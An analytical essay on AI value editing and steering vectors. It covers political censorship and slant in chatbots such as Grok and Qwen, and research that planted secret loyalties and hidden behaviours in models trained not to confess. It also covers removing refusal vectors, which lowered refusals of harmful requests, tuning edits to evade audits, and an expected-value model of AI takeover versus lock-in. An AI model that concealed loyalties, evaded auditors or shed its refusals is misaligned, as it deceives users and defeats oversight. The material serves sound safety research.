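The most prominent paper on this danger, Ball and Hackemann's *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building A Censor's Toolkit* (2026), uses China's rules and Grok as its main evidence. It argues that alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make models behave as intended, can serve good or bad purposes. A method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Ball and Hackemann are concerned with people who deliberately misuse these methods, not with models that develop their own aims. The two harms they consider are censorship, which makes information unavailable, and manipulation, which distorts what users believe, often without their noticing.

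Every form of alignment suppresses or alters some output, so they need a criterion for misuse. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision.

The human rights test works well for censorship, since refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre plainly restricts access to information. The test works less well for a slight lean in voting advice, because the user can still find every relevant fact. The private interests test covers that case, and Grok's changes on Musk's behalf are a good example. But it might also cover a company that quietly makes its chatbot more flattering to keep subscribers. Ball and Hackemann accept that some cases will remain disputed,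 such as those on the line between free speech and hate speech.

They then compare three stages at which a controller can act. Data filtering decides what a model learns from. Post-training includes preference training and training on written guidelines. Run-time control means system prompts and classifiers that block questions or answers. Ball and Hackemann rate them as follows:

| | Data filtering | Post-training | Run-time control |
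|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Training pipeline | Weights | Running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

There is evidence of political use at each stage. Chinese companies filter training data with lists of forbidden keywords, and the Communist Party's newspaper has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Filtering can also affect models that nobody meant to censor. Western models avoid some topics when users write in Simplified Chinese, because much of the available text in that script has already passed through state censorship.

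For post-training, Ball and Hackemann cite a report that Chinese regulators expect developers to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the party. These figures far exceed the minimums in the 2025 standard, so developers may be doing much more than it requires. At run time, the Chinese model Yi-large wrote an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then replaced it with a refusal while journalists watched, presumably because a filter had caught it.

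Ball and Hackemann also answer critics on both sides. Some critics might want to stop alignment research altogether. They might argue that adults should be free to ask a model for whatever they like, just as nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, would then help protect freedom, much as VPNs do for people behind a national firewall. Ball and Hackemann reply that models without safeguards can help criminals and have contributed to suicides, and that the stakes will rise as AI acts more independently.

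Other critics might think the danger is exaggerated, because governments can ban a model they dislike and democracies have courts and laws against manipulation. Ball and Hackemann answer that the law protects people only where a state is willing and able to check what models do. In the United States, the Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship but might protect a company that slants its own model. They don't directly answer the point about bans. One possible answer is that people usually know when their government has blocked a chatbot, but may not realise that anything is missing from a slanted one.

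The paper makes a strong case that controllers already use alignment methods for political ends. It doesn't show that value editing adds to the danger, because none of its three stages or documented cases involves value editing.

### Does imprecision hold controllers back?

In Ball and Hackemann's comparison, deeper control takes more effort. Writing a new prompt takes minutes but leaves the model unchanged, while filtering the training data shapes what a model knows but requires a whole training run. A value edit could be quick and lasting, since an editor can find a steering vector in minutes and store it in the weights. But any controller powerful enough to worry about can already use prompts and training. Editing would add to its power only by offering something these methods do not, and the obvious candidates are fewer side effects, less effort and better concealment.

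Interpretability could add to controllers' power by reducing the side effects of changing a model's values, as Grok illustrates. Musk wanted a less progressive chatbot, but Grok moved left on a third of the questions and praised Hitler. A controller that can't change one opinion without disturbing many others risks embarrassment with each attempt, and the strange results alert the public. By this argument, imprecision is an accidental safeguard that precise value editing would remove.

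Public embarrassment was a weak safeguard in xAI's case. On 15 July 2025, about a week after withdrawing the instruction, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. The scandal delayed Musk's project and led the company to apologize, but Musk remained interested in Grok's opinions and the company kept trying to change them. A state that has kept foreign chatbots out of its market could tolerate even more embarrassment, because its citizens would have fewer alternatives.

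It is not yet clear that value edits have fewer side effects than prompts. Steering vectors for rival moral theories had nearly the same effect on what models wrote, and vectors for moral foundations also shifted models' politics. A controller who steered a chatbot towards respect for authority could get unwanted changes on other issues, as xAI did with its "politically incorrect" prompt for Grok. That prompt was very vague, though, and a carefully worded one would probably have done less damage, so the Grok case may make prompting look worse than it is.

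Another reply is that training already gives controllers the precision they need. Chinese developers can teach a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen Square but answer others about Chinese history. A company can also give a model a strong political slant without editing its values, perhaps unintentionally. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US election races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to recommend anyone when asked the same question.

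Tapan Parikh, who led the study, then repeated 30 races with web search turned off. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, while Grok named nobody in 27 and a Democrat in the other three. GPT's preference therefore seems to come mostly from the model itself. Grok's seems to depend on what it searches for and which sites it reads. Those sites included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers. A controller that wanted a partisan chatbot could adjust the search tool instead of editing the model's values.

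The reply is less convincing when the controller wants to change a model's whole outlook. The social media company Gab built its chatbot Arya on what it calls Christian values and conservative principles, but in the *Post*'s test, Arya gave left-leaning answers twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab has far less money than a leading developer, but xAI has plenty of money and has also struggled with Grok. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their output. Training and prompts seem to work well for blocking a list of topics or changing a model's answers on a single issue, but much less well for making it consistently conservative.

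Value editing could fill that gap, because a steering vector is supposed to shift a general disposition. But researchers have the least evidence that edits are precise when the target is a disposition like conservatism, because it combines many values that an editor may not want to move together. A direct test would shift one model's politics by the same amount with a prompt, with further training and with an edit, then count how many unrelated answers each method changed. Precise political edits could add a good deal to a controller's power, but they don't explain any of the cases so far.

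### A different model for every market

Lower cost matters little to a company that only wants to change its own chatbot, since a new system prompt costs almost nothing and a leading developer can afford further training. It matters more to a controller with little money, such as Gab, which could try steering an open model in an afternoon but would need skilled staff to do it well.

Cost could also matter when one company serves many countries. Ball and Hackemann worry that a developer seeking access to the Chinese market might apply China's restrictions to all its users, because fine-tuning a separate model for each region is expensive and complicated. Cheap edits would weaken that incentive, because the company could run one set of weights everywhere and add a different steering vector depending on the user's country.

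Country-specific vectors would be good for users in freer countries, who would no longer get a model shaped by the strictest government. Users in other countries could be worse off. A company can now tell a government that a special version would cost too much, but it would lose that excuse if the version needed only a vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. Smaller states, whose markets are not worth a separate model today, could then make their own demands. It is uncertain how many companies would comply. System prompts already allow different instructions for each country, so a vector's advantage depends on whether it holds up better than a prompt when users argue with the model.

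### Hiding the change

Instructions in a prompt are hard to keep secret. In February 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, found that xAI had briefly told Grok not to name Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI's head of engineering at the time said the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

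Even so, openness about prompts has limits. Willison noticed that xAI's explanation of the antisemitic posts quoted an instruction missing from its published prompt history. In the election study, each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. A controller can therefore hide a prompt, although the model might still repeat it to a user.

A value edit, like ordinary training, leaves no text for the model to repeat, so editing hides a slant from the public little better than training does. But fewer people inside the company have to know about an edit, because one engineer with access to the weights could make a steering vector alone. To slant a model through preference training, someone has to choose the examples, brief the people who rate the answers and run the training, which leaves records and potential whistle-blowers.

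Disclosure rules might also miss changes to a model's activations. Vought's guidance lets agencies ask vendors about training, system prompts, filters and bias tests, but it does not mention such changes. A vendor could reasonably read those categories as either including or excluding steering vectors.

A model's behaviour remains visible after an interpretability-based edit. The *Times* exposed Grok's drift by asking it the same questions repeatedly, and that would have worked just as well if xAI had used a steering vector. But the edit does hide the cause of the behaviour, which makes it easier for a controller to blame the training data and harder for anyone else to prove intent.

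Interpretability-based editing could also hide an employee's unauthorized change from the company that controls the model. In May 2025 an xAI employee, acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt. Grok repeated the claim in public, and xAI quickly removed the instruction. A steering vector would have been poorly suited to inserting such a specific claim, because steering is better at shifting attitudes than at supplying information. But an employee who wanted to make Grok slightly more hostile to immigration could have used one, and colleagues would not have found the change by reading the system prompt.

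## Detecting and undoing a value edit

If an employee secretly edits a company's chatbot to oppose immigration, the company has to find the edit and then remove it. It may manage one and not the other. Journalists can show that a chatbot is biased without being able to change it, and someone who downloads an open model can remove a behaviour without learning who put it there.

Detecting a value edit and undoing it both depend on access to the model. A controller has the weights, earlier copies of them and the training records, and runs the service. An outside auditor may get to inspect a model's internals but usually can't replace the version people use. The public can only chat with the model, unless the developer has released the weights.

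### Steering a model away from political refusals

The best evidence that outsiders can undo a controller's choices comes from Chinese open models, which often refuse to discuss subjects politically sensitive in China. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) subtracted a steering vector for refusal from the activations of three Qwen3 models. They then asked the models 340 questions about sensitive Chinese politics and made 100 harmful requests. An AI judge counted an answer as a refusal if it dodged the question or recited the government's position, so politer evasions did not improve a model's score.

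| Model | Political questions refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion weights, reasons before answering | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4 billion weights, reasons before answering | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| 4 billion weights, answers directly | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

The researchers did not aim to eliminate political refusals entirely, because they thought some of the questions could incite insurrection. They suspect that the small models represent all refusals in much the same way, so removing one kind weakens the others.

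The result for the large model is impressive but probably overstates how well steering works, because it was the best of eight combinations of method and data. The other seven reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests to between 81 and 92 per cent. The steered model also lost about nine points on an engineering exam, though its scores on most other tests barely changed.

Earlier that year, *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) studied three smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but on politically sensitive prompts they skipped it 60 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with at most about 5 per cent for harmful prompts. Cyberey and Evans built a vector for skipping the reasoning and subtracted it from the model with 7 billion weights. The model then explained why the Tiananmen Square massacre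 is a taboo subject, which it had declined to do before. The evidence for this model consists of sample answers and next-word probabilities, so it can't be compared directly with the refusal rates above.

One of the samples shows that undoing censorship is not neutral, because whoever picks the steering strength also picks the model's answer to a contested question. Asked about Taiwan's independence, the unsteered model upheld the One-China principle. Mild steering made it acknowledge that the issue is complex, and steering three times as strong made it recognise Taiwan as an independent nation.

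### What steering cannot restore

García-Ferrero and colleagues counted refusals and did not check whether the new answers were true. They also point out that steering can only bring out information already in the model. If a developer had kept every account of a massacre out of the training data, subtracting a vector would produce uninformed or made-up answers. The Qwen models still contained a great deal of information about the subjects they refused to discuss, including opposing viewpoints, which suggests that filtering a subject out of such large datasets is difficult.

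Refusal is also an unusually easy target, since anyone can tell whether a model has answered. An edit that makes a model somewhat more respectful of authority is harder to undo, because the editor has to know how respectful the model was before, and can only guess without the original model.

Whether an edit can be undone also depends on its arithmetic. If a controller stored a steering vector in the model by replacing b with b + αv, anyone who knows αv can subtract it and recover b exactly. Removing a direction, however, destroys information. If an edit sets the second number in every state to zero, (3, 1) and (3, 5) both become (3, 0), and the original can't be determined from the edited state. An editor could train the model to use the direction again, but might not get the original behaviour back.

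A controller can avoid these difficulties by reloading an earlier copy of the weights. People who can only chat with the model have the fewest options. They can argue with it or instruct it to act against the edit, but Jin and colleagues' value edits worked about as well when a prompt told the model to violate the edited value.

### Searching for a hidden loyalty by conversation

Questioning a model through a chat window is more useful for detection, at least when the edit affects many answers. Repeated questions were enough to expose Grok's drift, but they work much less well for a *secret loyalty*, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines as an undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state.

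Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a secret loyalty to a particular politician in three Qwen2.5 models. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met this condition, and in no more than 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that lacked the extreme views or concerned a different politician.

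The researchers then questioned the models using five techniques, such as asking directly or writing the start of a confession for the model to complete. They never detected the loyalty without knowing who the politician was, even when they knew what set off the behaviour. When they did know who the politician was, the most successful technique worked 17 per cent of the time. An automated auditor given all the information drew out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its attempts. However, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of attempts before it was trained to be loyal, so even a fully informed auditor needs an unaltered model for comparison.

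This failure occurred partly because the loyalty appeared less reliably in the automated audits than in conversations like those used for training. A loyalty that seldom appears also does less damage, but a well-funded attacker could probably make it appear more reliably. Testing every combination of politician and trigger would be expensive. With 100 politicians, 50 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 100,000 conversations.

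Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When one in eight conversations came from the loyalty data, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from it. When only one in 32 did, one of the three highest-rated conversations came from it, which would still be enough to start an investigation. A company could use this check to catch an employee who tampers with training data, but not someone who adds a steering vector, because that doesn't change the training data.

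The largest comparison of auditing methods supports the distinction between broad and narrow behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including loyalty to a foreign power and opposition to AI regulation, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour about 37 per cent of the time, a generous figure because it could submit up to ten guesses. The investigator found flattery easily because it appeared in nearly every answer, but often saw no sign of a secret loyalty.

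The best tools raised the success rate above 50 per cent without looking inside the models. One of them had the model write the user's side of the conversation. A model that secretly praised only Anthropic's researchers wrote users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, which revealed the trigger. Ordinary chatbots don't offer this function, so a member of the public would usually have to rely on plain conversation. The success rate also depended heavily on how the developer had planted and concealed the behaviour, so a controller can try several methods and keep the one that is hardest to detect.

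Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to overtly sabotage the company. Catching a model that acts on loyalty to a controller only in rare circumstances is much harder.

### Translating activations into plain language

An auditor with access to internals can also look for signs of an aim that the model never mentions. An *activation oracle* is a copy of a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert an activation v from the suspect model into the oracle by changing the oracle's own state h to

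h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

so that the inserted vector has the same length as h. This is steering, with the suspect's activation as the steering vector. The auditor then asks the oracle an ordinary question, such as what the model is trying to achieve.

Across 20 models that had learned to hide a word, the oracle named the word in 21 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52. Both results are improvements, but an auditor who believed every answer about the hidden word would still be wrong about four times in five.

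In AuditBench, oracles were the best of the tools that use a model's internals. They raised the investigator's success rate from 0 to 88 per cent on one group of models that secretly opposed AI regulation. Across all the behaviours, however, the best conversational tools did better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators often gave up on a useful tool too soon or followed false leads from it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a similarly mixed record for probes, including an earlier test in which they failed on a model with a hidden goal. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the possibility that an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that, in which case the auditor learns little more than from reading the conversation.

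A *natural language autoencoder* needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation h in a passage of text z, and a second model R to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training makes the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

as small as possible. The trained systems recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

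Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the researchers also tested it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted aim. That model had learned to exploit the supposed biases of the automated grader used in AI training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. AI investigators using the autoencoder worked out the cause without seeing the training data, which investigators with earlier tools had not reliably managed. The method requires a good deal of access to the suspect model, because the autoencoder began as a copy of it and was trained on a layer just before the middle. The output of another autoencoder, trained on a layer two thirds of the way through, described some of the model's odd habits but not the reason for them.

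The descriptions also contain invented details. For example, an autoencoder's description of a text about a dynasty may include a king who is not in the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces this to the training objective, which does not penalise a false addition if R still rebuilds the same activation. Suppose a description reads "the model favours tradition because a minister demanded it", and the minister is invented. If "favours tradition" is enough for R to rebuild the activation, the objective does not penalise the mention of the minister.

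In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true description of an activation ranked above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked above fluent versions of itself containing one to four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. An auditor can therefore use a description as a lead, but it would be reckless to accuse a controller based on one sentence.

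*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) comes closest to testing whether such tools can detect a value edit. Bazzani and Mossing added steering vectors for 58 concepts to layer 12 of Qwen3-8B, then checked whether the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned the concept. Their standard autoencoder, built for layer 24, mentioned it more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. A version that read 28 layers at once was more sensitive, so an auditor who reads only one layer may miss an edit made at another. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones made the descriptions more accurate but less sensitive to the added vectors.

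In the same study, the autoencoders improved early in training at judging whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer, and then stopped improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest a more basic limit, which is that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Detecting a loyalty largely depends on that information, because the auditor wants to know whether the model's advice would have been different if another politician had stood to gain.

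### Comparing a model before and after

An auditor who has both the original and the edited model can do much better. In the earlier toy example, the vector for tradition was (2, −1, 2). One question gives the state (1, 2, 0) before the edit and (3, 1, 2) after it. Another gives (1, 0, −1) before and (3, −1, 1) after. Subtracting the state before the edit from the state after it gives (2, −1, 2) both times, so the auditor can undo the edit by subtracting that vector.

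Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. The oracle could often name the subject of the advice, such as risky investments, even though the prompts had nothing to do with money, and it did about as well as the best existing method. But real updates usually change many things at once. If a developer made a small political edit during a major update, the difference would also reflect everything else the model had learned.

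The controller can compare model versions more easily than outsiders can, because it has every earlier version. An xAI engineer who suspected a colleague of editing the model's values could compare this week's model with last week's. An outside auditor would have to ask for both versions, and might also need to inspect the running service, because steering can change a model's behaviour without changing its stored weights.

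### Do the same tools serve both sides?

Optimists about interpretability can argue that whatever lets a controller edit a model also lets others detect and undo the edit. The mathematics gives this some support, because a vector that can be added can also be subtracted. García-Ferrero and colleagues used their refusal vector both to reduce refusals and to increase them. Adding it to the 80-billion-weight model raised refusals of questions about world politics from 25 to nearly 50 per cent with little effect on other subjects, and to 72 per cent with a modest effect. When they pushed for 100 per cent, the model also refused most ordinary requests. Autoencoders work both ways too, turning activations into descriptions and descriptions back into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude's plan for a rhyme and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", with matching changes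 throughout. They then turned the original and edited descriptions into activations and steered with the difference, which worked about half the time.

The argument is strongest for open models. If a developer in Beijing trains a model to avoid a subject, a researcher in Spain can download the model and reverse much of the effect. Cyberey and Evans acknowledge that a criminal could use the method as easily as a dissident could. In eight other models, their general refusal vector lowered the average probability of refusing a harmful request from 66–97 per cent to 2–16 per cent.

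Even with open weights, the controller has an advantage over an auditor because it knows which value it changed, while the auditor has to search. The controller can also run published detection tools on its own model and adjust the edit until they find nothing. In AuditBench, one group of models disclosed their hidden behaviour on about half of the held-out prompts that asked about it, and further training reduced this to about 2 per cent. Auditors could respond by keeping some of their tests private. A corrected copy helps only people who know about it and can run it. Most users will stay with the official app, and in China the legal duty to uphold socialist values would apply to any company that offered an uncensored version to the public.

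The argument is weak for a closed model. The developer decides whether auditors get in, what they may examine and for how long. Auditors who find a political slant can publish the finding, but only the developer can change the model. Public pressure may persuade a company that worries about its customers, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that ordered the slant and controls the press. The tools still protect the developer against its own staff, because the company can search for an unauthorised edit and reload an earlier version.

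### Values that users set for themselves

Another possibility is to let each user decide. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested this with 152 real value profiles, which they chose for their diversity from a survey of 959 Americans. Each profile scores 19 of Schwartz's values relative to the person's own average. For each request, an AI classifier rates how relevant each value is, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system calculates

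priority = importance to the user × relevance to the request

Suppose someone asks whether to leave the family business. The person's scores are 1.0 for tradition, 0.6 for security and −0.8 for achievement, and the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each score by its relevance rating gives priorities of 1.0, 0.3 and −0.8, so the model should emphasise tradition and security, the two highest.

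Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured how well the values in Llama-3.1-8B's answers matched the order of each person's priorities. The average correlation was 0.13 without personalisation and 0.37 when a prompt named the two chosen values. Adding steering vectors to the prompt raised it to 0.48, and adding small trained adapters instead raised it to 0.52. Steering without the prompt reached only 0.34. An AI judge rated the reasoning somewhat worse under the strongest methods. Another AI rater scored the values, but human readers saw a much smaller change. On a six-point scale, their rating of how strongly an answer expressed the chosen values rose from 4.44 to 4.62 with the prompt alone.

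People who cared most about power, status or achievement got the worst match. The researchers suspect that these priorities conflict with the cautious, prosocial manner that models learn in training. So a service could offer everyone the same settings and still represent some people's values better than others'.

Letting users adjust a model's values would take some power away from controllers, because a model that gives different advice to a traditionalist and a libertarian does not push the same outlook on both. But the developer still chooses which values appear in the settings, which requests count as involving those values, and how far users can adjust them. A government could let users choose any balance between tradition and adventure but offer no setting for dissent.

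The developer could also secretly combine its own edit with the user's. Suppose a slider lets users add between −1 and 1 units of a tradition vector, and the developer always adds 2 more. The total then ranges from 1 to 3, so every setting would make the model more traditional than it was originally, even though users would see that the slider works.

A technically able user of an open model can choose any vector and check that there is no second one, but users of a closed model have only the controls the company provides. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested a version of Google's Gemini, they could not steer it or train adapters for it, so they relied on prompts, which raised the correlation from 0.06 to 0.35.

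Advice that fits a person's values is probably more persuasive to them, so a company that holds millions of personal profiles could use them to argue for its own position in the terms each user finds most convincing. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think no change to the method can prevent this, because the ability to persuade comes with the ability to personalise. They recommend telling users when an answer has been tailored to their values, and using a profile only with consent that the user can withdraw.

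## Weighing protection against lock-in

Letting users adjust a model, auditing it, and steering it back all limit a controller's power, but they don't eliminate it. Some risk of lock-in will therefore remain wherever developers edit values. Whether that risk is worth accepting depends on how much editing lowers the chance that AI systems seize control from humanity, and on how bad each outcome would be.

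### A simple model

Suppose the future can go one of three ways. An AI takeover has probability p and value V_T. If there is no takeover, the world may become locked into a controller's values, which has probability q and value V_L. Otherwise its values stay open to change, and the future has value V_O. The expected value of the future is then

pV_T + (1 − p)[qV_L + (1 − q)V_O]

Now suppose that editing models' values lowers p by a and raises q by b. Replacing p with p − a and q with q + b, then subtracting the original expression, gives the change in expected value:

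a[qV_L + (1 − q)V_O − V_T] − (1 − p + a)b(V_O − V_L)

The term that begins with a is the benefit of protection. A future without a takeover is worth qV_L + (1 − q)V_O on average, and subtracting V_T gives the gain from avoiding a takeover. Multiplying by a limits this gain to the takeovers that editing prevents.

The term containing b is the expected loss from lock-in. V_O − V_L is what the world loses when a locked-in future replaces an open one, and b is the added chance of that happening. A controller can lock in its values only if AI systems have not taken over, so the term also includes the factor 1 − p + a, the chance of avoiding a takeover once editing has begun.

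Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) splits the value of any action similarly. An action's "existential impact" comes from changing the probability of a catastrophe, and its "trajectory impact" comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. If takeover is the only catastrophe and V_T is 0, the two formulas are the same.

For example, let p = 0.10, a = 0.02, q = 0.20 and b = 0.03, with an open future worth 1 and a takeover worth 0. If V_L = 0.3, the benefit is 0.02 × 0.86 = 0.0172 and the cost is 0.92 × 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.0193, so editing lowers the expected value by about 0.002. If V_L = 0.6, the benefit is 0.0184 and the cost is 0.0110, so editing raises the expected value by about 0.007. The benefit equals the cost when V_L is about 0.37.

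These numbers are only illustrative. None of the editing experiments gives a figure for a or b, and a could even be negative if editing taught models to hide their aims. Estimates of q are hardly better. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years at 10 per cent, but a coup might not last, and lock-in could happen without one.

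The example is more useful for showing how much extra lock-in risk is worth accepting to reduce takeover risk. With V_L = 0.3, removing one percentage point of takeover risk justifies up to about 1.3 extra points of lock-in risk. With V_L = 0.6, it justifies up to 2.5. People who disagree about editing may therefore agree about its effects and differ only over how bad lock-in would be.

### If audits expose hidden control

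Editing could also have a negative b, because the research that lets a developer edit a model also helps auditors find what a controller has hidden in it. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Marks and colleagues in which methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover a model's hidden objective, while direct questioning never did.

If editing adds 0.03 to q but audits that use the same research subtract 0.04, then b = −0.01. With V_L = 0.3 and the other inputs unchanged, the loss from lock-in becomes a gain of 0.0064, and the total change is about +0.024.

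This result supports the audits rather than the edits. If society had the audits without the edits, a would be 0 and b would be −0.04, and the change would be 0.90 × 0.04 × 0.7, or about +0.025. Adding the edits would make things slightly worse. Audits justify editing only if they require it, for instance because auditors have to change a feature to learn what it does. But auditors can do that on a test copy, without anyone editing the model that the public uses.

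### How moral views change the inputs

Someone who puts survival first will care mainly about a. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) criticises a related view, common among people who expect superintelligent AI, that everything depends on alignment because aligned AI would solve all other problems. If lock-in matters little compared with survival, V_L is close to V_O. Setting both to 1 in the example makes the change +0.02.

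But Bostrom counts any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, and Forethought counts an inescapable global totalitarian regime as one. If lock-in is as bad as a takeover, so that V_L = 0, the change is −0.012. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* defends the focus on existential risk this way, suggesting that most harmful lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the world less than a tenth as good. Maxipok alone therefore doesn't settle whether to accept value editing.

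Other longtermists give more weight to how good the future will be if humanity survives. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) takes this position, and MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to 0 but make the future 5 per cent worse at all times. If the original future is worth 1, the government adds 0.01 by preventing extinction and subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse, so it does more harm than good. Similarly, lowering p from 0.10 to 0.08 raises the expected value by about 2.2 per cent when V_T is 0, but an editing programme that also made every future without a takeover 3 per cent worse would more than cancel that gain.

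Lock-in can seem almost harmless to someone who believes that people will converge on the right values. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. A surprising number of draft readers of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it. If they are right, V_L would be close to V_O.

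Forethought doubts this because a dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out. Today's moral agreement may also reflect how little people have reflected so far, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles. Convergence also requires powerful people to keep revising their views, which a value lock-in prevents. If only open futures converge on good values, believing in convergence raises V_O without changing V_L, so lock-in would lose more value.

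Pluralists object to one party's values governing everyone. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs want AI development to uphold pluralist values and the political institutions that protect them. A variety of values may also produce better results. Forethought imagines people with common-sense values shaping the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, settle all the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, whereas a single controller could leave one of them with almost nothing.

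This lowers V_L, but a still matters. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* compares locking in modern values to the Romans locking in theirs, but also insists on preventing AI from destroying the world first. A pluralist might add that imposing values on people wrongs them even if the results are good. The formula leaves out that wrong unless V_L includes a penalty for it.

A controller who is confident in its values will put V_L above V_O. MacAskill explains the appeal of this view in Forethought's essay on path-dependence, without endorsing it. Leaving values open could seem equally reckless to a liberal who fears a future fascist regime and a fascist who fears liberal democracy. With V_L = 1.1, the example gives +0.023, and lock-in counts as a benefit.

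Rival controllers can't all be right about this. Suppose three of them each value their own lock-in at 1.1 and each of the others' at 0.2. If all three are equally likely to win, each should value lock-in at 0.5 on average. The whole editing programme is then worth only +0.004 to each, while a programme with the same protection and no added lock-in risk is worth +0.018. All three would do better if they agreed to edit for safety but not ideology, provided they could enforce the agreement.

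In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) tentatively leans toward the view that a human dictatorship could be worse than an AI takeover. He argues that developers reward AI systems for kindness far more consistently than evolution rewarded humans. Someone willing to seize the world is also likely to be unusually ruthless, and people can be sadistic or vengeful in ways that an AI system probably wouldn't be.

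One objection is that an AI takeover would be evidence that alignment training had failed. Davidson replies that it would mainly show a failure to make the AI accept human control, and that the AI's other values might still be fairly good. He is less sure about future systems, which may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity. A commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* says that several researchers had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

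If V_T = 0.5 and V_L = 0.3, the example gives −0.012. Preventing a takeover is still good, because the average alternative is worth 0.86, more than the 0.5 for a takeover, but the benefit is smaller than before. If the probability of lock-in were much higher, at q = 0.8, the average alternative would be worth only 0.44, and even a purely protective edit would do harm.

People who don't have a dictator in mind also disagree about V_T. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem empty no matter how much moral reflection it contained, with Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" to humanity.

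An edit could also change V_T directly. MacAskill told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that an AI's character could affect how good the world would be if AI took over. If an edit raises V_T by c, it adds (p − a)c to the expected value. With c = 0.1, it adds 0.008, which turns the original −0.002 into a gain. Teaching a model kindness could therefore be worthwhile even if it never prevented a takeover.

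### Sorting protective edits from contested ones

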